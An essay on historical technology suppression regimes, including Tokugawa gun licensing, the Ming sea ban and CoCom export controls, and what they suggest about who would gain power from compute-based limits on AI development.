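# Historical technology suppression regimes and who held power under them

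## What a technology suppression regime is and why limits on AI compute raise the question

A technology suppression regime is a lasting set of rules and enforcement that an authority uses to keep others from making, owning, using or trading a technology. Governments have imposed such regimes on firearms, seagoing trade, machine tools, computers and nuclear weapons. This history now also bears on the question of who would end up holding power if an authority became strong enough to stop others from building advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

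Proposals for limits already exist. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, sketched ways for the United States to slow its own companies, and Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed shifting computing power away from work that makes AI more capable. People who disagree about such limits can still share the worry that they could concentrate power. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, warned against regulation that centralises power in the name of safety, and wanted open development of AI models instead. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes nearly the opposite view of restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith thinks governments should build the capacity to hold AI back, because safety research takes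 time and a race leaves little time for it, but his most salient concern about restraint is that it might concentrate power in dangerous ways.

Power concentration here means a lasting shift of decisions, force or wealth to fewer hands, with fewer means for others to resist or reverse it. Every ban needs an enforcer, meaning the person, office, state or coalition that decides what the rules forbid and punishes breaches. The enforcer gets a budget and some say over other people's affairs, but this shift of power may not last if a court or an election can take both away.

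### Three kinds of regime

Regimes differ most clearly in whom they restrict. When rulers restrict their own subjects, they have officials and soldiers on the spot, and the subjects often already own the technology. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867, dealt with firearms under these conditions.

A government may instead reserve an activity for the state and bar private individuals from it. China's Ming dynasty first issued its maritime ban (*haijin*) in 1371, prohibiting private sea trade and unauthorised travel abroad while official missions continued to carry goods.

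A state may also deny a technology to foreigners. It has no authority over them, so it tries to stop its own exporters and those of its allies from selling to them. Western states did this to communist countries from 1949 to 1994 through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, where they agreed on what not to sell.

These cases fit the definition imperfectly. The shogunate regulated firearms but did not abolish them, contrary to the popular story that Japan gave up the gun. The Ming ban applied mainly to trade, so it counts as technology suppression only to the extent that it also affected ships and sailing skills. CoCom's members could still use everything they withheld from others, so their experience is better evidence about a group that tries to keep a technology to itself than about a society that gives one up.

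The freedom that CoCom's members kept is an example of an exemption, which lets the enforcer or those it favours keep using what others may not. Exemptions can be informal or written into a treaty, as they are for nuclear weapons. They matter a good deal for AI because a limit on AI could combine all three kinds of regime. A government could forbid its own companies to build systems above a certain size, let a state laboratory continue building them, and deny rivals the necessary equipment.

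Carlsmith points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and that a domestic AI regulator could likewise say "stop" and "go" without controlling any AI of its own. He argues that keeping the regulator separate from the technology is harder between hostile states, because there is no neutral third party to regulate them.

### Compute, chips and thresholds

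Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A program runs enormous quantities of text or other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers on which its answers depend, step by step. This work is arithmetic, and it requires computing power, or compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that "compute" can mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation that goes into training a model.

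The hardware consists mostly of AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations at once. The first were graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers had designed to draw images on screens. Researchers began using GPUs for AI around 2010 to 2012, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers now link thousands of AI chips together in data centres. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and the infrastructure around it in the third quarter of 2026.

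The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Any workable rule has to distinguish total FLOP, which measures the size of a training run, from FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip or group of chips and is often confusingly shortened to FLOPS.

Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second (a one followed by 15 zeros), about the rated speed of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Suppose also that 40% of that speed goes into useful training. Ten thousand such chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. They would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. A hundred thousand chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

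A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run is forbidden or needs approval. Existing laws use such thresholds more mildly, to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to the Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

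A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers many more models than one of 10²⁶. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, put the cost of a training run at roughly $10 million for the lower threshold and $100 million for the higher, at the prices of the time, and guessed that far more companies had paid for the cheaper kind. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ FLOP and only 2 were above 10²⁶.

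Proposed thresholds for outright bans vary even more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Only four name a threshold, and their bans start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. Licensing or monitoring requirements start as low as 10²² FLOP. Some proposals also limit processing speed. One would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that speed, a developer would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit would probably constrain developers before the limit on total computation did.

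All these numbers are rough proxies for how dangerous the finished model will be, which is harder to measure. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ operations. Every ban in *How to Catch a GPU* that covers training as a whole would have allowed it. A threshold low enough to cover such a system would also cover many harmless ones of the same size.

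The compute needed for a given level of capability also falls over time, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest of those rates, or in about seven months at the fastest.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had been recommending a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and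 likely to fail to mitigate risk". Defenders of thresholds can answer that a threshold may be changed, but then somebody needs the authority to change it, and that authority is part of an enforcer's power.

Limits target chips, even though the number is so rough, mostly because the alternatives look worse. Anyone who has an algorithm or a dataset can copy it for almost nothing, and the copies remain even if the original is withdrawn. Sastry and colleagues mention the US government's unsuccessful attempts in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Finished models are also easy to copy. Barnett puts the weights of the leading openly released models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

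Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make them easier to govern. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill data centres and draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can keep others from using them, and two users cannot have the same processing time. They are quantifiable because inspectors can count them and look up their speeds. Finally, their supply chain is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Making the chips and building the machines are both chokepoints, meaning steps in production or trade that few suppliers control and all users need. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, and in August 2026 Barnett still described the supply chain as extremely concentrated.

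The people who make this comparison have a stake in the matter, as some of them acknowledge. Several of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, a leading AI developer, and Heim and colleagues say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason. They also call control of compute a "double-edged sword".

The case for controlling chips is stronger for training than for use. Barnett puts the hardware for training a leading model at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. To keep a dangerous model from being trained, a government therefore has to watch a modest number of very large data centers, but to stop people from running one that already exists, it may have to watch small clusters almost everywhere. Most proposals therefore concentrate on training, and more intrusive enforcement becomes relevant mainly if that fails.

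Chips are easy to measure and withhold, which makes them attractive to a regulator but also raises the worry about power. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that states and companies will tend to take exclusive control of such a resource unless somebody prevents it. Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that as governments gain control over compute, powerful actors, including companies, may try to use that control for their own ends. Neither argument establishes that this would happen, but the historical record can show what earlier enforcers did with comparable control.

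### Power, cost and stability

Comparing cases as different as Ming China and the Cold War requires common measures. The first is power, assessed before the restriction, while it was in force, and afterwards. Only a fairly strong ruler can disarm subjects or close a coast, so the strength of a ruler who imposed a ban may have owed little to the ban. It is easy to skip the earlier period, but a historian who does so may well mistake the cause of a restriction for its effect.

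People besides the enforcer can gain too. When the authorities grant permits to some and refuse others, the holders earn a licence rent, which is the extra profit they make because their competitors have no permit. Officials who issue the permits may take a share. Smugglers profit for much the same reason, since a ban raises the price of what they carry.

Cost covers money, lost trade, lives and military weakness. Spending on patrols and inspectors is the easiest part to find, because treasuries keep accounts. Lost trade was never recorded, so estimates of it depend on guesses about what merchants would otherwise have done. Military weakness is even harder to assess, because it may go unnoticed for generations and then suddenly become obvious when an opponent arrives who never accepted the restriction. It also matters who paid. A licence rent, for instance, moves money from buyers to permit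 holders, so it belongs under power at least as much as under cost.

The dates of a law are not enough to measure a regime's stability. CoCom existed for 45 years and the shogunate for 264, but a rule may remain law long after officials have stopped applying it, or lapse and come back, so the years of actual enforcement need to be counted separately. Leakage, the flow of the technology past the controls through smuggling, theft, resale or independent invention, also needs to be measured separately. How a regime ended matters too, because power is distributed differently after a government repeals a ban in an orderly way than after the government and its ban collapse together.

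A longer-lasting restriction is not necessarily better, since someone who fears the technology will want the restriction to last, but someone who fears the enforcer may want it to end sooner. Even a decades-long pause on AI would be much shorter than the Tokugawa shogunate. Carlsmith guesses that a large, committed coalition could use compute controls to hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, and potentially for "decently longer", but that a pause of decades might well fail as training methods improve.

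## How a restriction gives power to those who enforce it

An enforcer can gain power from a restriction in four ways. It can exempt itself, decide who gets a licence, gain a right to inspect other people's property, and gain grounds to punish them. A complete ban that also binds the ruler allows no exemptions or licences, but someone still has to look for offenders and punish them.

### Exemptions

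An exemption from a weapons ban makes its holder stronger relative to those who must comply. Suppose a ruler and a rebellious lord own 1,000 guns each, and the ruler confiscates the lord's. The ruler has no more guns than before but now faces an opponent without any. If the ruler gives up guns too, the advantage goes to whoever is stronger with older weapons, so even a ban that applies to everybody can favour one side.

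Several enforcers can share an exemption, as CoCom's members did, but each could then profit by selling the technology to outsiders. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states resist the temptation to sell more easily when a few of them hold most of the world's power. A larger group has more trouble coordinating, and some of its members will want to sell to their adversaries' enemies.

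### Licences

A simple formula gives the size of a licence rent:

licence rent = (price under the restriction − cost) × quantity

Suppose a government issues 1,000 permits, each for one unit of some device. Each unit costs 10 to supply, including an ordinary return for the seller's work and capital, and buyers pay 30 because of the restriction. The rent is (30 − 10) × 1,000 = 20,000.

The permit holders and the officials who choose them then divide the 20,000. If each holder pays an official 8 for a permit, the officials receive 8,000 and the holders keep 12,000. An official who can pick freely among many applicants could demand nearly 20 per permit. Even an honest official has some power, because a holder who stands to lose 20 when a permit expires has a reason not to offend whoever renews it. The government could instead auction the permits, which would send most of the rent to the treasury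 and leave officials with less discretion.

A tighter restriction does not always produce a larger rent. If the government halves the number of permits and the price rises to 60, the rent grows to 25,000, but if the price reaches only 45, the rent falls to 17,500. With no permits there is no licence rent, although smugglers and any officials they bribe may still profit.

Import licences can be worth very large sums. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), the economist Krueger estimated their value in Turkey from a sample of goods that made up about a tenth of the country's imports in 1968. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties, taxes and landing charges. Wholesalers sold them for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed a 50% markup for the wholesalers' ordinary costs, which left 1,404 million as the value of the licences. At the same rate,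 licences for all imports would have been worth about 15% of Turkey's gross national product.

Krueger put the rents from several kinds of government control in India in 1964 at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3% of national income. Import licences accounted for 10.3 billion of this. Krueger acknowledged that the Indian figures are crude. She calculated the one for imports by assuming that licences were worth 75% of the value of the goods, which was probably cautious, since an official committee had put their worth at 100% to 500% of face value. However, both countries were licensing a large part of their foreign trade, and permits for a single technology would normally be worth much less.

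Some of the rent is lost because people spend money and effort competing for it. Krueger describes how the form of this competition depends on how officials allocate the permits. When permits are given out in proportion to factory capacity, firms build factories they do not need. When permits are divided equally among applicants, too many small firms apply. When officials use their own judgement, businesses pay for trips to the capital, offer bribes, hire officials' relatives or promise officials jobs after retirement. Even the bribes can lead to waste, because the prospect of receiving them leads people to spend years studying and waiting for a government post.

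In Krueger's model, people keep joining this competition until it pays no better on average than farming. The resources they use up are then worth as much as the entire rent. In the example of the 1,000 permits, the applicants and would-be officials could together waste the equivalent of 20,000, leaving nobody richer on average. But the officials would still decide who gets a permit, so licensing can give them power over people even where it gives them little lasting wealth.

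A government can let everyone compete for licences and accept the waste, or restrict the competition and openly favour a few. Krueger points out that giving one importer a monopoly will generally leave the country with a higher total income than letting many compete, and that an outright prohibition may also do less damage than a quota. The monopoly is worrying for anyone concerned about power, because it saves resources by giving the whole rent to one importer.

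### Inspection and punishment

Inspectors learn more about a business when the restricted activity is hard to recognise. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* contrasts nuclear power with AI. Anyone who starts building a nuclear power plant in the United States will attract notice fairly early, but a data centre that is training an AI model may be hard to tell from one that is updating a search engine. To tell them apart, an inspector might need to see what the chips are doing, and would then learn a good deal about the owner's business that has nothing to do with the ban.

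A right to inspect usually comes with the power to delay, because the owner has to wait for approval. AI Impacts reports that safety oversight has made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. It suggests that regulators lean towards refusal because the public blames them when something they approve goes wrong and gives them little credit when it goes well. Regulators can behave this way without wanting more power. Their power is also limited to one industry, and a regulator that can stop a power plant may have no way to keep a government in office.

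Enforcers benefit most from having grounds to punish when many people break the rule. If 1,000 workshops make a forbidden device and officials can prosecute only 20, they may choose the workshops of their political opponents. Because every charge would be true, this abuse is hard to prove.

People may also hold back from a technology when nobody enforces a restriction. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas mentions in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that the English did without mechanised sawmills for centuries because many wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. England lost whatever the sawmills would have saved, but there were no permits to sell and no inspectors to pay. Research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) is a less clear example. According to AI Impacts, climate scientists and activist groups effectively prevented it, and after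 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Prestigious scientists evidently influenced what others studied, but they could not fine or imprison anyone.

### Why rulers block technologies that would make them richer

The four routes describe what an enforcer may gain once a restriction exists, but not why a ruler would want one when a productive technology normally brings in more tax. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that rulers block innovation when they fear it will make them lose their position, and calls this the political replacement effect.

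New technology may threaten a ruler by enriching a group that then competes for power, as industry enriched factory owners in the nineteenth century. It may also move unrest to new places. A ruler who knows which few provinces are dangerous can concentrate troops there, but has to spread the same troops over the whole country after a large economic change. The people who gain from the technology could in principle offer to compensate the ruler for these risks, but Acemoglu and Robinson think that no such promise would be credible, since nobody can force the winners to pay a ruler who has lost power.

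A simplified version of their condition is that a ruler blocks a technology if

chance of survival without it × income without it > chance of survival with it × income with it

Suppose a ruler has a 0.9 chance of staying in office without the technology and an income of 100. With the technology, income rises to 130 but the chance of staying in office falls to 0.6. Blocking is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 to the ruler and adopting is worth 0.6 × 130 = 78, so the ruler blocks the technology, even though adopting it would make the country 30% richer.

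Now suppose a foreign rival has adopted the technology and might invade. If this threat cuts the ruler's chance of survival without the technology to 0.5, blocking is worth 50 and adopting is worth 78, so the ruler adopts. The ruler would do the same at any chance below 0.78. The example also simplifies the original model by leaving the chance of survival with the technology at 0.6. In the original model, the rival can also endanger a ruler who adopts, but is less likely to succeed.

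Income that a ruler receives only while in office strengthens the motive to block. Suppose blocking is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 to a ruler and adopting is worth 0.6 × 130 = 78, so the ruler adopts. If the office also brings in another 100 whichever choice the ruler makes, blocking is worth 0.7 × 200 = 140 and adopting 0.6 × 230 = 138, so the ruler blocks. Acemoglu and Robinson had rents from land in mind, but licence rents could have the same effect if they go to the ruler. A restriction might then help create an interest in further restrictions.

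The most surprising result concerns political competition. One might expect blocking to become steadily more common as rulers become more secure, but in the model both very insecure and very secure rulers adopt the technology. Blocking occurs only in between. The original condition for adopting is

α × P(½ + μ) ≥ P(½ + γμ − (α − 1))

Here α is the factor by which the technology multiplies income, and μ measures how hard it is to replace the ruler, so a low μ means strong competition. γ measures how much more secure the ruler is if the technology stays out, and P keeps each probability between 0 and 1. With α = 1.1, γ = 2.5 and an income of 100 without the technology, the choices are as follows.

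| Security of the ruler (μ) | Value of blocking | Value of adopting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 0.5 × 110 = 55 | Adopt |
| 0.2 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.7 × 110 = 77 | Block |
| 0.5 | 1 × 100 = 100 | 1 × 110 = 110 | Adopt |

The insecure ruler adopts the new technology because citizens would probably replace a ruler who denied them the extra income. The very secure ruler can adopt it without danger. The ruler in the middle row is fairly safe as long as nothing changes, but has a lot to lose if something does.

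Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to the nineteenth century. They describe politics in the United States as competitive and the landed elites of Britain, and later Germany, as secure, with Russia and Austria-Hungary in between. Tsar Nicholas I allowed only one railway line between 1825 and 1855, and the Austrian emperor Francis I refused a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia began large-scale railway building only after it lost the Crimean War, and Japan similarly rushed to modernise after American warships arrived in 1853.

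They call these interpretations "necessarily speculative", and the caution is warranted because they had no independent measure of how secure each elite felt. They therefore risk calling an elite secure because it is already known to have accepted industry. Milner and Solstad tested the outside-threat part of the theory more broadly, following 20 technologies, from railways to telephones, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. They measured how far a few states dominated the world's population, industry and military strength, and treated a more even spread as a sign of stronger competition between states. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated than average, use of the technologies per person grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, about 31% faster.

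Milner and Solstad also found that changes in the distribution of power helped predict later changes in technology adoption, but they found no such relation in the other direction. Sweden's parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century, but it reversed itself soon after the Crimean War broke out in 1853. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that tests of timing cannot establish a cause. Their data also show only how fast technology spread, not whether rulers had been holding it back out of fear.

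Acemoglu and Robinson's model explains why a ruler might want to restrict a technology much better than it explains how far the restriction would increase the ruler's power. In the model, a ruler who blocks a technology only keeps a position that the technology would have weakened. There are no licences to sell and no inspectors, and blocking costs nothing to enforce.

### How a list of cases can mislead

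Comparing how enforcers fared in historical cases can be a misleading test of whether suppression concentrates power, because strong rulers find it easier to impose bans. Enforcers may therefore seem to have gained power from bans that had no effect on it.

Imagine ten strong rulers and ten weak ones. A strong ruler has an 80% chance of still holding power a generation later and a weak one has a 40% chance, whether or not they impose a ban. Eight of the strong rulers impose bans, but only two of the weak ones manage to. On average, 7.2 of the ten rulers with bans will keep power, compared with 4.8 of the ten without. Somebody who didn't know which rulers were strong to begin with might credit the bans with the whole difference.

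The surviving records are also biased. An edict that officials never managed to enforce may leave little trace, so a list of bans will tend to contain the ones that worked. Technologies that nobody built are even easier to overlook. In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas gives the example of the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton nuclear weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which was never built. People remember dangerous weapons that were built better than those that were abandoned, and Maas concludes that they probably underestimate how often restraint has happened. They may also assume that a government dropped a project because it could never have worked, when the real reason was a treaty, public pressure or a quarrel between ministries.

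Maas reports about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. AI Impacts labels part of its own list as plausible cases that it has not investigated. Such lists are useful for finding cases to study, but the number of entries would not mean much. Maas's examples include the flying shuttle, which weavers lacked for some five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it. Another is early electric cars, whose decline Maas attributes to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine. Weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation. Maas also includes the popular but mistaken story of a 250-year Tokugawa firearms ban.

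Gaps in the record probably make the danger of giving power to enforcers look greater than it is. If failed bans are missing, enforcers look more successful than they were. If cases of restraint without an enforcer are missing too, as the sawmills easily might have been, suppression will seem to require a strong authority more often than it does.

### Comparisons that would separate cause from effect

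The best comparison would be between two equally strong rulers, only one of whom then imposed a restriction. Suppose each controls 50 of the 100 fortresses in their own country. Twenty years later, the ruler who banned private guns controls 70 and the other controls 65. The ban accounts for about 5 of the first ruler's 20 new fortresses, because the second ruler gained 15 without one. This works only if the reason for the ban had nothing to do with the rulers' prospects. A ruler who banned guns because they had nearly won a civil war would have gained fortresses anyway.

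Another approach is to compare how the same rulers treated different technologies. In *Guns and Books*, Cosgel, Miceli and Rubin (2009) ask why Ottoman rulers readily accepted firearms but objected to the printing press. They argue that guns brought in revenue and made revolt less attractive, while printing would have weakened the religious authorities who gave the ruler legitimacy. The general strength of the Ottoman state cannot explain the difference, since the same state made both choices. *The political economy of mass printing* (2012), by the same economists, extends the comparison to Europe, where rulers had come to rely less on religious authorities before the press arrived and so had little reason to stop it.

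This comparison, however, assumes that Ottoman rulers restricted printing. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story of a ban by two sultans to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers adopted in the nineteenth century and later historians repeated. Rulers could still have discouraged printing without a ban. But if they did little to stop it, its slow spread needs another explanation, and much of the contrast with firearms disappears.

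Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, applied a similar idea on a larger scale, to data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over 215 years. They reasoned that producers of an old technology will pay for political barriers only if the new one is a close enough substitute that barriers could save them. Lobbying has little point when the new technology is vastly better or has no real predecessor. They therefore expected weak courts or military rule to slow close substitutes more than other new technologies, and the data supported this. Because both kinds spread under the same institutions, a country's general poverty or disorder is a less likely explanation for the difference.

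Comin and Hobijn's study still examines how politics affects technology. It shows that some kinds of government make blocking easier, and they say that their method does not detect the fear of losing power that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Testing whether blocking then makes a government stronger would require tracking the enforcer's revenue, armed force and freedom from challenge beyond the end of the restriction. For example, power that came from licences should shrink when the licences lose their value, whereas power that came from winning a war would probably remain.

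## Licensing weapons instead of abolishing them: firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan had been in civil war for decades when Portuguese travellers landed on the island of Tanegashima in 1543 with matchlocks, guns that fire when a smouldering cord touches the powder. The island's lord bought the guns and had smiths copy them, and within two years smiths in three places were making their own. Historians have questioned this story, because traders and pirates may already have brought guns from Southeast Asia, but the weapon certainly spread fast. When Japan invaded Korea in the 1590s, gun units made up about 30% of its forces, according to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026).

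In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that Japan abandoned firearms for more than two hundred years. The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, had spent their lives mastering the sword and resented peasants who could learn to shoot quickly. According to Perrin, the rulers made gunmaking a government monopoly and allowed very little production, and guns gradually went out of use. Japan rearmed only after American warships arrived in 1853.

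Perrin wanted to show that people can refuse a technology they have already mastered. Watt (1979), reviewing the book for Dartmouth's alumni magazine in *A Giant Step Back*, doubted that one episode in a closed, feudal country at peace could prove this. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, suggests that the story appealed to people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. Advocates of gun control later cited Japan as a success. David Kopel, an American gun-rights advocate, accepted the same story but concluded that Japan could disarm its people only because it was a dictatorship. If Kopel were right, Japan would be strong evidence that suppressing a technology goes together with concentrating power.

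Both sides relied on events that did not happen. From the 1980s, the historians Manabu Tsukamoto, Hisashi Fujiki and Koichi Takei studied domain and village records and found that people of every class had owned guns throughout the period. Enomoto thinks so many English-language writers missed their work because it was published in Japanese. However, the historian David Howell made a similar case in English in 2009.

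### The sword hunt of 1588

Accounts of Japan's disarmament usually start before the Tokugawa, with Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who unified the country. In 1588 he issued an edict known as the sword hunt. *天正十六年七月八日付秀吉朱印状二種の公布状況* (Yabe 矢部, 2021) prints the edict's text, which has three articles.

In the first article, Hideyoshi forbade peasants in all provinces to own swords, short swords, bows, spears, guns or any other weapons. He explained that peasants who hoarded weapons withheld their taxes and plotted uprisings, and that their fields lay idle once he had punished them. Lords and their officials had to collect all the weapons and send them in. In the second article, he promised that the swords and short swords would not go to waste but would become nails and clamps in a great Buddha he was building, which he said would help the peasants in this life and the next. In the third, he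 preached that peasants who owned only farm tools and worked hard would see their descendants prosper, and he cited a legendary Chinese emperor who had put fine swords to use as farm tools.

Nine days later a diarist at a temple in Nara recorded a rumour that the real motive was to stop uprisings.

The first article reads like total disarmament, but Enomoto points out that the second mentions only swords and short swords, and officials collected mostly blades. In one county of Kaga province, with about 3,400 households, they took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 700 daggers and 160 spears, according to Samurai Archives' *Sword Hunt*. Galindo García notes that the Kaga record mentions no guns. A 1590 list from Senboku district has 26 guns and 2,980 swords and short swords. Officials probably left peasants' guns alone, since later surveys found so many, though peasants may have owned few at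 the time. Hideyoshi's government also explicitly allowed some peasants to keep guns for shooting animals. It seems to have banned firing guns in three areas near his castle, but people there could still own them.

Officials cared more about swords because wearing them was a sign of rank. Hideyoshi wanted warriors to fight and villagers to farm, and a villager with two swords at his belt looked like a warrior. Officials cared less about the weapons he kept at home. Later rules show the same concern with appearance. In 1619 the Satake domain forbade commoners to wear certain hairstyles, narrow drooping moustaches, red lacquered sheaths and short swords longer than 49 centimetres. The shogunate let some townspeople in Edo, its capital, carry long swords until 1683, and after that they could still own them.

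Historians disagree about how widely even the sword hunt edict was sent. Fujiki thought Hideyoshi had sent it to almost all the territory he controlled. Yabe found few lords who had received it. Twenty-eight lords had sworn obedience to Hideyoshi at a ceremony three months earlier, and Yabe finds evidence that only one of them was sent the edict. He concludes that Hideyoshi meant it mainly for western lords who had missed the ceremony, to teach them their place in his hierarchy. Missing documents are weak evidence, since copies may have been lost and a lord did not need one to act. Yabe himself notes that Maeda Toshiie held a sword hunt later that year without having received the edict. If Yabe is right, though, Hideyoshi was trying to control lords at least as much as peasants.

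### Guns in the villages

Under the Tokugawa, villagers owned guns openly and some domains counted them. Enomoto takes these figures from Fujiki's research.

| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major parts of Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 | |
| Major parts of Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 | |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | more than 1,000 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
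| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436 | 955 households |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 | |

In Kumamoto the number of guns rose by a third in seven years. In 1633 Hosokawa Tadatoshi, the lord who ordered the count, told his peasants to carry short swords and fined those who did not.

The Matsumoto figure comes from an inspection, and villagers did not keep all the guns the inspectors found. Galindo García reports that, in what is apparently the same inspection, officials examined 1,040 guns, confiscated 500, and registered 439 for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence. Villagers lost nearly half their guns but still had more than twice as many as the warriors. A villager's gun was worth less in battle than a trained soldier's.

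The licensing system depended on those three purposes. A hunter and a farmer might hold identical guns on different terms, according to SamuraiWiki's (2012) summary of Howell's research. Hunters owned their guns outright because they depended on them for their living. A farmer's gun nominally belonged to the authorities, who lent it out for the growing season or the year. In theory the farmer then returned it and reapplied, but many families probably kept the same gun for generations. The authorities very rarely issued licences for self-defence.

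Each domain kept a register of guns, but villagers handled most of the daily administration, including deciding who was fit to have one. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year. His village refused because people thought him selfish, and gave the gun to somebody they trusted. Villagers also sealed unused guns, and when a gun broke, they had to report the repair or replacement so that the domain could update its register. Neighbours knew far more about an applicant than a castle official did, and had more to lose if he misused the gun.

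In 1610 the shogunate forbade peasants to use bows, spears or guns in disputes over land or water, and it threatened to kill every member of a village that disobeyed. Such a threat takes little effort to enforce because it gives villagers a reason to restrain each other, but carrying it out means killing people who have done nothing. There are records of villages with hundreds of weapons that held back from fighting their neighbours because they feared the government. Villagers also had less need to fight than during the civil wars, since they could now take a quarrel to court and rely on the domain to deal with bandits. It is hard to say how much of the peace came from the threat and how much from the courts.

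The shogunate tightened its rules on guns in stages, often after some disturbance involving masterless samurai. In 1657 it restricted guns in the Kantō, the region around Edo, to hunting and protecting crops. In 1661 it told lords and officials there to license hunters and confiscate all other guns, and it repeated the order in 1675, presumably because many had ignored it. The shogun Tsunayoshi extended similar rules to the rest of the country. From 1685 people needed their lord's permission to use a gun, and in 1687 the shogunate appointed a commissioner to find unregistered guns in the Kantō. Under Tsunayoshi, who is famous for his laws against harming animals, most farmers could fire only blanks to scare off boar and deer.

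This strict period lasted about 25 years. Three months after Tsunayoshi died in 1709, the shogunate let farmers load live ammunition, and by the 1720s it was encouraging them to borrow guns. Many guns were never registered. In the late 1830s inspectors found unregistered guns in 498 villages in the Kantō. SamuraiWiki reports that people kept most unregistered guns in plain sight and had failed to cope with the paperwork.

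### How far the shogunate controlled gunmaking

Perrin's argument is stronger on production than on ownership. In the usual account, the shogunate made Nagahama the only authorised centre of gunmaking in 1607, put a magistrate in charge and paid the gunsmiths a stipend even when they made nothing. Galindo García repeats this account and calls the result a de facto state monopoly. Much of the account, however, rests on an essay by Astroth, whom Enomoto lists among those who believe that Japan prohibited weapons for centuries.

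Other figures in Galindo García's article make a complete monopoly doubtful. Gunsmiths in Sakai, a port near Osaka, made 3,883 guns in 1653, when Nagahama was supposedly the only place allowed to make any. Gunsmiths in both towns later lost customers to local makers elsewhere. Galindo García also describes a fall in Nagahama's production, from 387 guns between 1625 and 1673 to 284 between 1706 and 1714. But if these numbers are totals, yearly output rose, because the second period is only nine years long.

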